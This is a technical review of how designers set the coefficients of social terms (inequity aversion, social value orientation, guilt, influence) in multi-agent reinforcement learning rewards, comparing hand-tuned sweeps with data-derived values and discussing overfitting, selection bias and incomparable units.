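# Hand-chosen and data-derived coefficients for social terms in multi-agent reward functions

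## What a social coefficient is and what it changes

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each learning to increase a number called its reward. Agents that consider only their own rewards often exploit one another, so designers commonly encourage cooperation by adding a social term to the reward, which depends on what happens to the other agents or on the agent's effect on them. The term may penalize an agent for earning more than the rest of the group or for making a choice that leaves a partner worse off. The social coefficient is the number that multiplies this term, and it sets how much the term counts relative to the agent's own reward. Most designers choose the coefficient by judgement or try several values and keep the best. A few have tried to derive it from the game's payoffs or from measurements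 of people.

### Agents, games and dilemmas

An agent in reinforcement learning observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to raise its expected total reward. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

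*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines the Markov game, the standard model for several agents, by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted. Each agent also has its own reward function, which depends on every agent's actions. Social terms apply mostly to mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests only partly overlap. These games fall between team games, where all agents receive the same reward, and opposed games, where the rewards sum to zero. No single policy is best in a mixed-motive game, because a policy's value depends on what the other agents do. Researchers therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

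Some mixed-motive games are social dilemmas. In the simplest case, each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Four payoffs describe the two-player version: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator; and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, require that R exceed both P and S, and that 2R exceed T + S so that taking turns exploiting each other does not beat mutual cooperation. They also require a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both.

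The same structure appears in games with many players and many steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tests groups of five agents in a game called Cleanup, where an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. An agent earns more by staying among the apples while others clean, but if nobody cleans, nobody earns anything.

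### Four social terms

Nearly all the social terms in this field enter the reward in the same way:

$$U_i = r_i + w\,G_i$$

Here $r_i$ is agent i's extrinsic reward, the reward the environment gives before any social term is added. $G_i$ is the social term, negative if it is a penalty, and $w$ is the social coefficient. The agent learns to maximise $U_i$. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) brought two useful terms from social psychology into multi-agent reinforcement learning. The "given matrix" holds the payoffs that the rules set, and the "effective matrix" holds the payoffs as a player with social preferences values them. Changing the coefficient changes only the effective matrix.

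The simplest social term is the other player's payoff:

$$U_i = r_i + w\,r_j$$

At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 it values a point for its partner as highly as a point for itself. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, instead give an agent (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times the other's. This leads to the same choices as a weight of w when w = δ/(1 − δ), so a δ of one half corresponds to a w of 1. Readers who compare published coefficients therefore have to check which convention each paper uses. Xu and colleagues add up the payoffs of all the other players, so the same coefficient gives the others more combined weight in a group of ten than in a pair.

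Inequity aversion replaces the partner's payoff with the gap between payoffs. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the model in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games turn down unequal deals, and Hughes and colleagues turned it into a reward for learning agents:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

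The formula has two coefficients: α sets the loss from being behind others, a rough stand-in for envy, and β sets the loss from being ahead of them, a rough stand-in for guilt. Dividing by N − 1, the number of other players, turns each sum into an average. The formula must be changed for a Markov game because two agents seldom collect apples at the same instant. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals of reward that decay over time. Each step multiplies an agent's total by γλ, where λ is a further setting, and adds the reward the agent has just earned.

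Social value orientation (SVO) comes from psychology and treats the split between self and others as an angle. McKee and colleagues compute the angle of the observed rewards and penalise the agent for its distance from a target:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}} - \theta(\vec R)\bigr|, \qquad \theta(\vec R) = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

The symbol $\bar r_{-i}$ stands for the average reward of the other agents. The angle is 0° when only the agent earns reward, 45° when the split is equal, and 90° when only the others earn reward. The designer sets the target angle, which the agent aims for, and w, which determines how large the penalty is for missing it.

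All three of these terms look only at outcomes. A guilt penalty also looks at who caused them. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, built a game in which two agents take turns to choose, on behalf of both, between a safe payoff and a lottery that pays a high or a low amount with equal chances, drawn separately for each. The agent that decides receives

$$U_d = \frac{1}{c}\Bigl(r_d - w\,\max(0,\ \mathrm{EV} - r_p)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{risky}\}\Bigr)$$

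EV is the lottery's average payoff, $r_p$ is what the partner received, and the last factor is 1 after a risky choice and 0 after a safe one. The term penalizes the deciding agent only if it made the risky choice and the partner received less than EV. The constant $c = 30$ scales the whole expression down to a convenient size for training.

In that game, w determines how much extra average payoff the decider needs to justify exposing the partner to risk. If the lottery pays h above or below its average, the partner falls short by h half of the time, so the social term lowers the decider's reward from gambling by wh/2 on average. With h = 15, the lottery is worth taking only if its average beats the safe payoff by more than 7.5 when w = 1, or by more than 3.75 when w = 0.5.

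### A prisoner's dilemma with a weight on the other's payoff

If the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both players add w times the other's payoff to their own, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3w to each player and mutual defection is worth 1 + w. Defecting on a cooperator is still worth 5, because the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5w instead of 0.

If the other player defects, cooperating is better when 5w > 1 + w, which means w > 1/4. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3w > 5, which means w > 2/3. These thresholds divide the range of w into three parts, and the table shows one value from each part beside the original game.

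| Value to the player | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Best reply to a cooperator | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Best reply to a defector | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

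When the social coefficient is below 1/4, defection dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. The social term therefore doesn't change how the agents should play. Above 2/3, cooperation dominates and the dilemma disappears.

Between the two thresholds, the game becomes like Chicken, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In the two stable pure-strategy outcomes, one player cooperates and the other exploits it. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise, each cooperating with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w). This probability rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one, and is 2/3 at w = 0.5. So two moderately altruistic agents may learn to cooperate some of the time, or they may settle into an outcome where one gets 5 and the other 0, which is more unequal than the result two selfish agents would reach.

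Salahshour and Couzin derive these thresholds for any two-player, two-strategy game. In their notation, the thresholds are (P − S)/(T − S) and (T − R)/(T − S), which equal 1/5 and 2/5 here. Converting δ to w gives 1/4 and 2/3. They call players in the middle band "conditional defectors" because these players cooperate with the selfish and defect on altruists.

The payoffs determine how players behave when w is between the two thresholds. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperating with a cooperator becomes the better choice once w exceeds 1/9, while cooperating with a defector still requires w above 1/4. Between those values, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. A coefficient of 0.2 therefore makes cooperation sustainable in this game, though it doesn't change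 either player's best choice in the first one.

The form of the social term also matters. If the original game uses inequity aversion instead, defecting on a cooperator leaves the player 5 ahead and is worth 5 − 5β, so a player whose partner cooperates has no reason to switch to defecting once β exceeds 0.4. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of α and β, because a player who cooperates alone ends up 5 behind and gets −5α, against 1 for defecting. Inequity-averse players can therefore sustain cooperation but have no reason to start it, whereas a player with w above 1/4 will cooperate even with a defector.

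### Why this is not ordinary reward shaping

An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything, so designers add intermediate rewards, a long-standing practice in reinforcement learning called reward shaping. This can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a bicycle-riding agent that rode in circles to collect its shaping reward.

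Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a single agent is safe from this. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the optimal policy. Nor does adding a reward of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to every state. A designer might let it rise as the agent nears the goal. The guarantee holds because the additions cancel. Each state's potential comes in as the agent arrives and goes out, suitably discounted, as the agent leaves. If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, the total over the whole episode is −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent did in between. A trip around a circle earns nothing in the end. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of addition is safe in every environment.

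With several agents, reward shaping has to preserve the set of Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves that set unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that any shaping reward that is not potential-based may alter the equilibria of some game.

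The social terms above are generally not potential-based, because designers add them to change the equilibria, which a potential-based term cannot do. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player makes one decision and the game ends. A potential-based term would add the same −Φ of the starting state to every player's reward whether it cooperated or defected, so mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium. Any term that makes cooperation an equilibrium therefore falls outside the guarantee.

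In ordinary shaping, a poorly chosen coefficient may slow learning but doesn't change the equilibria, because multiplying a potential-based reward by ten gives another potential-based reward, with a potential ten times as large. Scaling up a social term by the same factor does change the equilibria if the coefficient crosses a threshold. The converse proof shows only that such a change can happen in some game, not that it happens in every game. In the example, any w below 1/4 leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

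Potential-based shaping still has some use in social dilemmas. Devlin and Kudenko found in experiments that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it steers their exploration. That may be enough in a game where mutual cooperation is already one of several equilibria, but no potential will help where mutual defection is the only one. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) addresses the related problem of added rewards that distract an agent from its real task. It gives a method for converting these rewards into potential-based form and also discusses lowering their coefficient step by step to zero. Both approaches are sensible if the added reward is only meant to help the agent learn, but applying either to the social term in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would restore the original dilemma.

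### Units

A coefficient of 0.2 may represent very different amounts of concern for others in two papers, partly because the payoffs differ, as in the two prisoner's dilemmas, and partly because the units differ.

α and β are pure numbers. The gap between two rewards is itself in units of reward, so β = 0.4 means a loss of 0.4 points for each point of advantage, whether a point is an apple or a dollar. Multiply every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by ten and the condition for keeping up cooperation becomes 50 − 50β < 30, which still gives β > 0.4. The weight on the other's payoff behaves in the same way.

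The SVO weight w has to change with the scale of the rewards to keep the same effect. McKee and colleagues note that reward angles stay the same when all rewards grow or shrink together, so w has to be an amount of reward per unit of angle. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma have a target of 45°. Mutual cooperation is on target, while defecting on a cooperator produces an angle of 0° and a penalty of 45w, with w in points per degree. Cooperation therefore holds if 5 − 45w < 3, or w > 0.044. Multiplying all payoffs by ten changes the condition to 50 − 45w < 30, or w > 0.44, so the old weight is a tenth as strong relative to the payoffs. Rescaling every reward is the harmless change that Ng and colleagues describe for an agent without a social term, but it makes an SVO agent more selfish if w stays the same. Measuring the angle in radians also changes the threshold, to about 2.5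 for the original payoffs.

Xu and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they chose a social term built from logarithms of payoffs, which favours even distributions. Raw payoffs and logarithms are on different scales, so their sum has no clear meaning. Xu and colleagues therefore took the logarithm of the agent's own payoff too, which puts both terms on one scale but works only if all payoffs are positive.

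In the version of inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues use for Markov games, an apple stays in the fading total for many steps, and the agent is penalized for its lead at each step. If γλ were 0.9, a single apple's lead over agents with nothing would bring a total penalty of ten times β by the time it had faded. The β = 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues chose after a sweep is therefore not directly comparable with a β from a one-shot game, even though both are pure numbers.

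The value of the guilt weight w depends on the rating scale used to estimate it, although w should be a pure number. The partner's shortfall is in units of payoff, and the constant c divides both parts of the reward and so drops out of the comparison. Mehta and Shah estimate w = 1.118 from people's ratings of their own happiness on a scale from 0 to 100, as the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad outcome for which the person was responsible. This estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome, but they use it as points of payoff per point of shortfall. If the same people had given equivalent answers on a scale from 0 to 10, the estimate would have been 0.11, and the agents would have learned with a guilt weight a tenth as large.

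### Where the number comes from

A coefficient is hand-chosen if the designer sets it by judgement or by a sweep. In a sweep, the designer trains agents at several values and keeps the value whose agents score best in training. McKee and colleagues used a sweep to choose the SVO weight, scoring each value by the total reward the group collected. A sweep produces data, but all of it comes from the agents being designed, and the designer decides what counts as a good score.

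A data-derived coefficient is estimated from data gathered outside the training environment, usually measurements of people. Mehta and Shah's guilt weight is data-derived, even if one questions its units, because the term refers only to where a number comes from, not to its quality.

Values computed from the game are neither hand-chosen nor data-derived. For example, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to calculate that cooperation dominates above w = 2/3, without training an agent or asking people questions.

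## Why designers choose the number by hand

The games in the papers that established hand-chosen coefficients have no payoff table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. Agents walk around a map and pick up apples, and only a pattern of many steps, not a single choice, can count as cooperation. Hughes and colleagues considered it infeasible to derive the cooperative and selfish policies of such games analytically, so they trained agents to measure what each kind of policy earns. A designer who already has to train agents to measure the payoffs can easily train a few more to choose a coefficient.

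### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, which later papers reused, sometimes with small changes. In both games, five agents share a map, each sees only the area around it, and each apple gives a reward of 1. An agent can also fire a beam that reduces its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50, so punishment is possible but wasteful.

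At each step in Cleanup, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the water. No apples grow at that level, and each episode begins with slightly more waste than that.

Harvest requires agents to show restraint instead of doing work. The probability that an apple regrows depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. It is 5% per step with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An apple picked from a full patch therefore takes about 20 steps to regrow on average. With only one other apple nearby, it takes about 200 steps, a fifth of the 1,000-step episode, and a bare patch never recovers. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do so, they strip the map of apples.

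Hughes and colleagues confirmed that both games are social dilemmas by changing the rules for some of the agents. They stopped these agents from cleaning in Cleanup and from picking apples where few remained in Harvest. Even for this check, they had to train the groups before they could plot what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators changed.

### How three early papers set their coefficients

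Hughes and colleagues tested a range of values for both coefficients of inequity aversion and report their strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05. The larger coefficient, α, applies to being behind others, which agrees with Fehr and Schmidt's view that people mind being behind more than being ahead. But both values come from training results, not from measurements of people.

The two aversions suited different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead reached solutions in which two cleaned steadily. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way for such an agent to reduce its penalty, because it makes apples grow for the others. Aversion to being behind didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest it worked much better than aversion to being ahead. A single agent averse to being behind was enough to keep the apples growing by fining those who picked too fast,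 although the group lost a great deal to fines. Hughes and colleagues note that the designer also has to get the mix of averse and ordinary agents right.

McKee and colleagues expected the best SVO weight to differ between games, so they ran a separate sweep for each. They trained populations of 20 agents, all with the fully altruistic target of 90°. Collective return, the agents' total reward, was highest at w = 0.2 in HarvestPatch (a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples) and at w = 0.1 in Cleanup. They then used these weights for populations of 30 agents with various targets, some uniform and some mixed.

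| SVO targets in the population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (prosocial) | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The uniformly altruistic populations collected far more reward than the other uniform ones, but a few agents received most of it. Some agents had to eat the apples even though every agent had a target of 90°, and these populations split into a majority that worked for others and a minority that ate. McKee and colleagues point out that collective return can hide such inequality. They then compared populations by median return, and the mixed ones did better in both games. However, they had already chosen the weights by collective return in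 uniformly altruistic populations. The near-zero return of the 45° population in Cleanup may be partly due to a weight that was not tuned for it.

In the third paper, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reward an agent for changing what others do, whether or not the change benefits them. The reward compares two predictions of another agent's next action. One uses the action the influencing agent took, and the other averages over all the actions it could have taken. The influence reward increases with the difference between the predictions, and a social coefficient multiplies it.

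Jaques and colleagues raised this coefficient gradually during training, a method called a curriculum, over 20 million to 350 million steps. They chose the final value and how long the increase lasted by random search, which tries randomly drawn combinations of settings. When agents influenced one another through actions alone, the best final values were 0.146 in Cleanup and 0.224 in Harvest. When each agent had its own model for predicting the others, the best values were 0.620 and 2.521. With influence through messages, they were 2.752 and 4.825. The largest value is 33 times the smallest, although all six are for nominally the same social term. The three decimal places come from the random draw and don't indicate precision in the result.

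Jaques and colleagues give the best earlier collective rewards, from the agents of Hughes and colleagues, as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. The tuned agents of Jaques and colleagues exceeded both without seeing one another's rewards.

Jaques and colleagues also tried a plain weight on everyone else's reward, searching coefficients from 0 to 2 and finding 0.85 best in both games. But in every Cleanup group from that search that scored more than 20 in total, at least one agent's score was zero or negative. In Harvest, the group's score went up if one agent never learned to pick apples, because fewer agents were competing for them. They therefore excluded such runs from their main results.

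### A sweep in 2026

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) used a more careful version of the same method. It studies whether agents can learn to cooperate without access to one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and applies the prediction to what it observes happening to others, so an agent that has eaten apples can estimate what an apple is worth to another agent.

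Mohamed and colleagues put these estimates into three familiar social terms: inequity aversion, a form of social value orientation (SVO), and a bonus for the others' average outcome. They add the term to the reward in some agents, and in others they leave the reward unchanged and use the estimates to adjust how strongly training reinforces each action, which they call weighting the policy update. For comparison, they also train agents that receive the others' true rewards, including the inequity-averse agent of Hughes and colleagues.

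The experiments use Cleanup, Harvest with seven agents, and a short game called Escape Room. In the five-agent Escape Room, three agents must pull a lever in the same step, and lose 1 point each, before the other two can leave through a door and earn 10 each. Selfish agents never learn to pull the lever.

Mohamed and colleagues tuned the coefficients separately for each game and group size. They trained agents with each candidate setting three times, using different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. They scored each setting by the mean of the three results minus their standard deviation, which favours settings that work consistently. They chose one setting by collective return and another by Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls towards zero when any agent earns nothing. They then trained new agents from scratch with the chosen settings on eight new seeds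 and reported those runs.

Some of the coefficients the designers chose appear below. They picked all the Escape Room values based on collective return, and the Cleanup values based on one score or the other.

| Social term and where it enters training | Escape Room, 5 agents | Cleanup, 3 agents | Cleanup, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' average outcome, in the reward (true rewards) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
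| Penalty for being ahead, β, in the reward (true rewards) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Others' average outcome, in the policy update (estimated rewards) | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the coefficients for Cleanup are 33 to 100 times smaller than those for Escape Room. Much of that difference may come from the fading running totals, because an apple in Cleanup counts at many later steps, while an Escape Room episode lasts at most five steps.

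The third row hardly changes. Mohamed and colleagues rescale the agents' scores to a common spread before combining them in the policy update, so that one coefficient will have a similar meaning in every game. They warn that the resulting numbers are not comparable with coefficients in the reward, so a 3 in the last row doesn't represent more concern for others than a 1 in the first.

This paper retuned social terms that go back to Hughes and colleagues and to McKee and colleagues, used a newer learning algorithm, and took none of its coefficients from measurements of people. One paper cannot show how the whole field sets its coefficients today.

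### How good the reasons are

A designer who needs agents to keep a river clean has no obvious use for a coefficient that describes the average person. If β = 0.05 produces the cooperation the designer wants, the designer has no reason to change it just because the value estimated from people is different. This argument is strong when cooperation is the only aim.

Some designers need coefficients that may be rare among people. For *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues wanted a varied set of training partners, so they gave each agent its own SVO angle before training began. One angle was −15°, which makes an agent count others' rewards slightly against its own. They trained a selfish agent to play against these partners. In some games it coped better with unfamiliar players, but in the game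 based on the prisoner's dilemma it settled on a single way of playing and did poorly with new partners. Angles copied from a human population would have served this purpose only if they happened to produce enough variety among the partners.

The argument for choosing the coefficient by hand is weaker when researchers have a second aim. Hughes and colleagues also want to understand how people cooperate, and they hope for agents that handle complex tasks in a human-like way. McKee and colleagues suggest that social value orientation (SVO) could help agents adapt to people. The coefficient that leads agents to collect the most apples may be of little use for these purposes.

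Researchers who compare methods have another good reason to tune. If they gave every method the same fixed coefficient, one might win only because the number happened to suit it. Jaques and colleagues therefore put equal effort into searching the shared settings for their ordinary agents and their influence agents. This reason doesn't apply to someone building a single system.

The best coefficient also depends on how the agents learn, and the experiments support this point most strongly. Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalty by various amounts and found that its benefit disappeared. The penalty seems to work partly as an early warning that arrives while the agent can still connect it with its recent actions. Calculating which policy earns the most reward would miss that effect, because the calculation assumes that the agent already knows what each policy will bring.

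Mohamed and colleagues found another such effect in Cleanup. When they gave agents the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating and collected nothing in any tuning run. They attribute this to an agent appearing far ahead of a cleaner just after eating an apple, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. The penalty selected in the sweep was therefore weak.

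Mohamed and colleagues' remedy was to count the reward an agent could expect from its current position as well as what it had already earned. With this change and estimated rewards, a group of five inequity-averse agents collected 1,353 apples, compared with 964 for the group that had true rewards but not the change. The poorest agent received about 252 instead of 96. Mohamed and colleagues have not tested their explanation for the collapse directly, but a designer would be unlikely to discover the collapse without training agents.

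These results do not show that changing the learning algorithm alone changes the best coefficient much. Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with A3C and set the penalty for being ahead at 0.05. Mohamed and colleagues used a newer algorithm, PPO, and chose a similar penalty in Cleanup, 0.03, even though the group sizes and other details also differed. They also retuned their agents after restricting their view of the map, testing one-third, one and three times the old coefficients, and the best values changed little. The game and the point at which the social term enters training seem to matter more. This is a good reason to test any coefficient in training, but a weaker reason to ignore all outside estimates when choosing a starting value.

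Designers can also argue that they have no human data for their games. Researchers have long applied the inequity aversion model to laboratory games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. Those games have no changing map or running totals, so a coefficient from them has no direct meaning in Cleanup. The influence reward is even further from anything economists measure. Its coefficient sets how many apples a given difference between two predictions is worth, and it is hard to know what to ask people to find their value for it.

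For inequity aversion, though, the obstacle to collecting data is largely practical. Hughes and colleagues mention behavioural experiments in which people manage shared resources in settings much like video games, and researchers could ask people to play Cleanup in the same way. But recruiting them would take time and money that a sweep over coefficient values does not require.

A sweep is also convenient because it is simple, though a careful one takes considerable compute. For five-agent Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 candidate settings, with three runs of 5 million steps for each. That comes to 324 runs and about 1.6 billion steps for one game at one group size, before the final runs on new seeds.

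A sweep shows how much the outcome changes with the coefficient, which a single imported number cannot. McKee and colleagues plotted collective return against w and marked the populations in which some agents earned nothing. Hughes and colleagues give only their best-performing pair, so a reader cannot tell whether β = 0.1 would have done nearly as well or far worse. A designer who starts with a value from human data can run the same kind of sweep around it. Measuring sensitivity is therefore a strong reason to run a sweep, but not to keep the best-scoring value, which may fit the training conditions too closely.

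The best setting also depends on the score. In Cleanup, the two scores that Mohamed and colleagues used led to different settings in 18 of 63 cases. Among all their five-agent groups with social terms, a group with SVO and true rewards had the highest collective return, while the inequity-averse group that had collected 1,353 apples had the highest Nash welfare. On new seeds, the SVO group collected 52 more apples in total than the inequity-averse group, but its poorest agent received about 5, compared with about 252 for the poorest agent in the inequity-averse group.

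## What is lost when the number is tuned

A sweep finds the coefficient that scored best in one game, with one learning algorithm and a limited number of training runs. That may be enough for a designer who never changes any of these. Tuning causes problems for anyone who reuses the coefficient elsewhere, relies on the reported improvement, compares the number with one from another paper, or takes it as evidence about why people cooperate.

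### Overfitting to the training setup

The best evidence on overfitting comes from rewards for single agents, not from social coefficients. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward function. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and five had most recently worked on a multi-agent task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also reports trial and error in all eight driving projects whose authors described their design process.

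Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats some alternative in the conditions where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. They looked for this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number and dropped the combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, leaving 5,196 reward functions.

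They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They ranked the functions by true score and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. At 0.12, two randomly chosen reward functions appear in the same order in both rankings about 56% of the time. In a smaller experiment with four algorithms and 107 reward functions written by experts, five of the six comparisons gave values between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25.

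These correlations probably overstate the problem, because each score is an average of only ten runs, and random variation lowers a correlation even when the true rankings agree. But Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on the functions with the largest differences, and those differences persisted. Over all of training, agents using one function averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 with 0.99.

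In the second part of the study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could in the same grid world. The participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and tried about four reward functions each. The researchers then tested all of these functions with three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfit if a discarded function beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps on any of the three. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit.

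That threshold is lenient, because 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode. But some losses were much larger. One participant discarded a function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031.

Sixteen of the 30 participants also submitted functions that rewarded the wrong behaviour when food and water were far apart. Most participants rated how good each state was without considering how rewards add up over time. One gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent's best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A designer could easily make the same mistake with an inequality penalty that the agent pays at every step.

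Later work suggests that the problem varies from one coefficient to another. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, trained a simulated lunar lander on a fine grid of reward weights and learning settings. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the learning settings, while the best weight on tilting hardly changed. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes added rewards that were developed with one algorithm and also improved results with two others, but the agents also received a new description of the environment's state, so the rewards may not account for all of the improvement. For social coefficients, the main evidence is that Mohamed and colleagues found similar best values after restricting what their agents could see.

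The best answer to the overfitting objection is that designers can retune whenever something changes. Dierkes and colleagues go further and tune the reward weights and the learning settings together. With PPO, a simulated humanoid scored 4,464 when they tuned only the reward weights, 4,826 when they tuned only the learning settings, and 5,433 when they tuned both. Tuning both is a good solution for a designer with enough compute, but the resulting coefficient makes sense only alongside the settings chosen with it.

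Data-derived coefficients can have a similar problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of methods, a reward learned from behaviour under one discount factor is not guaranteed to be right under another.

### Circular evidence

Suppose a designer picks w because it gives the highest collective return, then reports that agents with this w achieve a high collective return. If the sweep included w = 0 and measured every value perfectly, agents with the chosen w could not do worse than selfish agents, which were among the candidates, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

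Random variation makes the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a sweep covers ten values of w that are all equally good, and the designer measures the return of each with a standard error of 100. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the designer will keep the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected size of the largest, in standard errors, is

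$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The factor of 10 appears because any of the ten errors could be the largest, and the ninth power because the other nine must all fall below x. The winner will therefore look about 154 points better than it is. If selfish agents are just as good and the designer measures them only once, the social term will seem to add about 154 points when it adds nothing.

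| Equally good values in the sweep | Average overstatement, standard error 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56 |
| 5 | 116 |
| 10 | 154 |
| 20 | 187 |
| 100 | 251 |

Running four times as many agents at each value halves these figures. They also shrink if one value is far better than the rest, because chance then rarely affects which value scores highest.

Booth and colleagues' results appear to show how picking out an extreme result can exaggerate a difference. Among their 107 expert-written functions, they picked out one that scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When they ran the comparison 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large but had fallen by almost half.

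Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for bonus rewards that help a single agent learn, using one method that concentrates on promising candidates and another that draws them at random. Each method tried 120 candidates, with three runs on each of two tasks, and Metoyer retrained the best three from each on ten new seeds per task. The first method's three finalists fell from scores of 0.68–0.71 to 0.50–0.60, while the three from random search rose to 0.62–0.63, overtaking the first group. Selection on noisy scores would explain the falls but not the rises. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty, but he tested neither explanation.

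Running the final evaluation on new seeds is an easy way to correct the overstatement, and Mohamed and colleagues do this for their final results. Papers can also report outcomes that were not used to choose the coefficients. McKee and colleagues chose their weights by collective return, so the equality they measured afterwards is a more independent result than the return.

### Numbers that cannot be compared

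Published coefficients, such as 0.05 for aversion to being ahead and 4.825 for influence over others, apply to different social terms with different units. A designer therefore can't average them to find a sensible starting value, and readers can't tell whether the field is converging on one.

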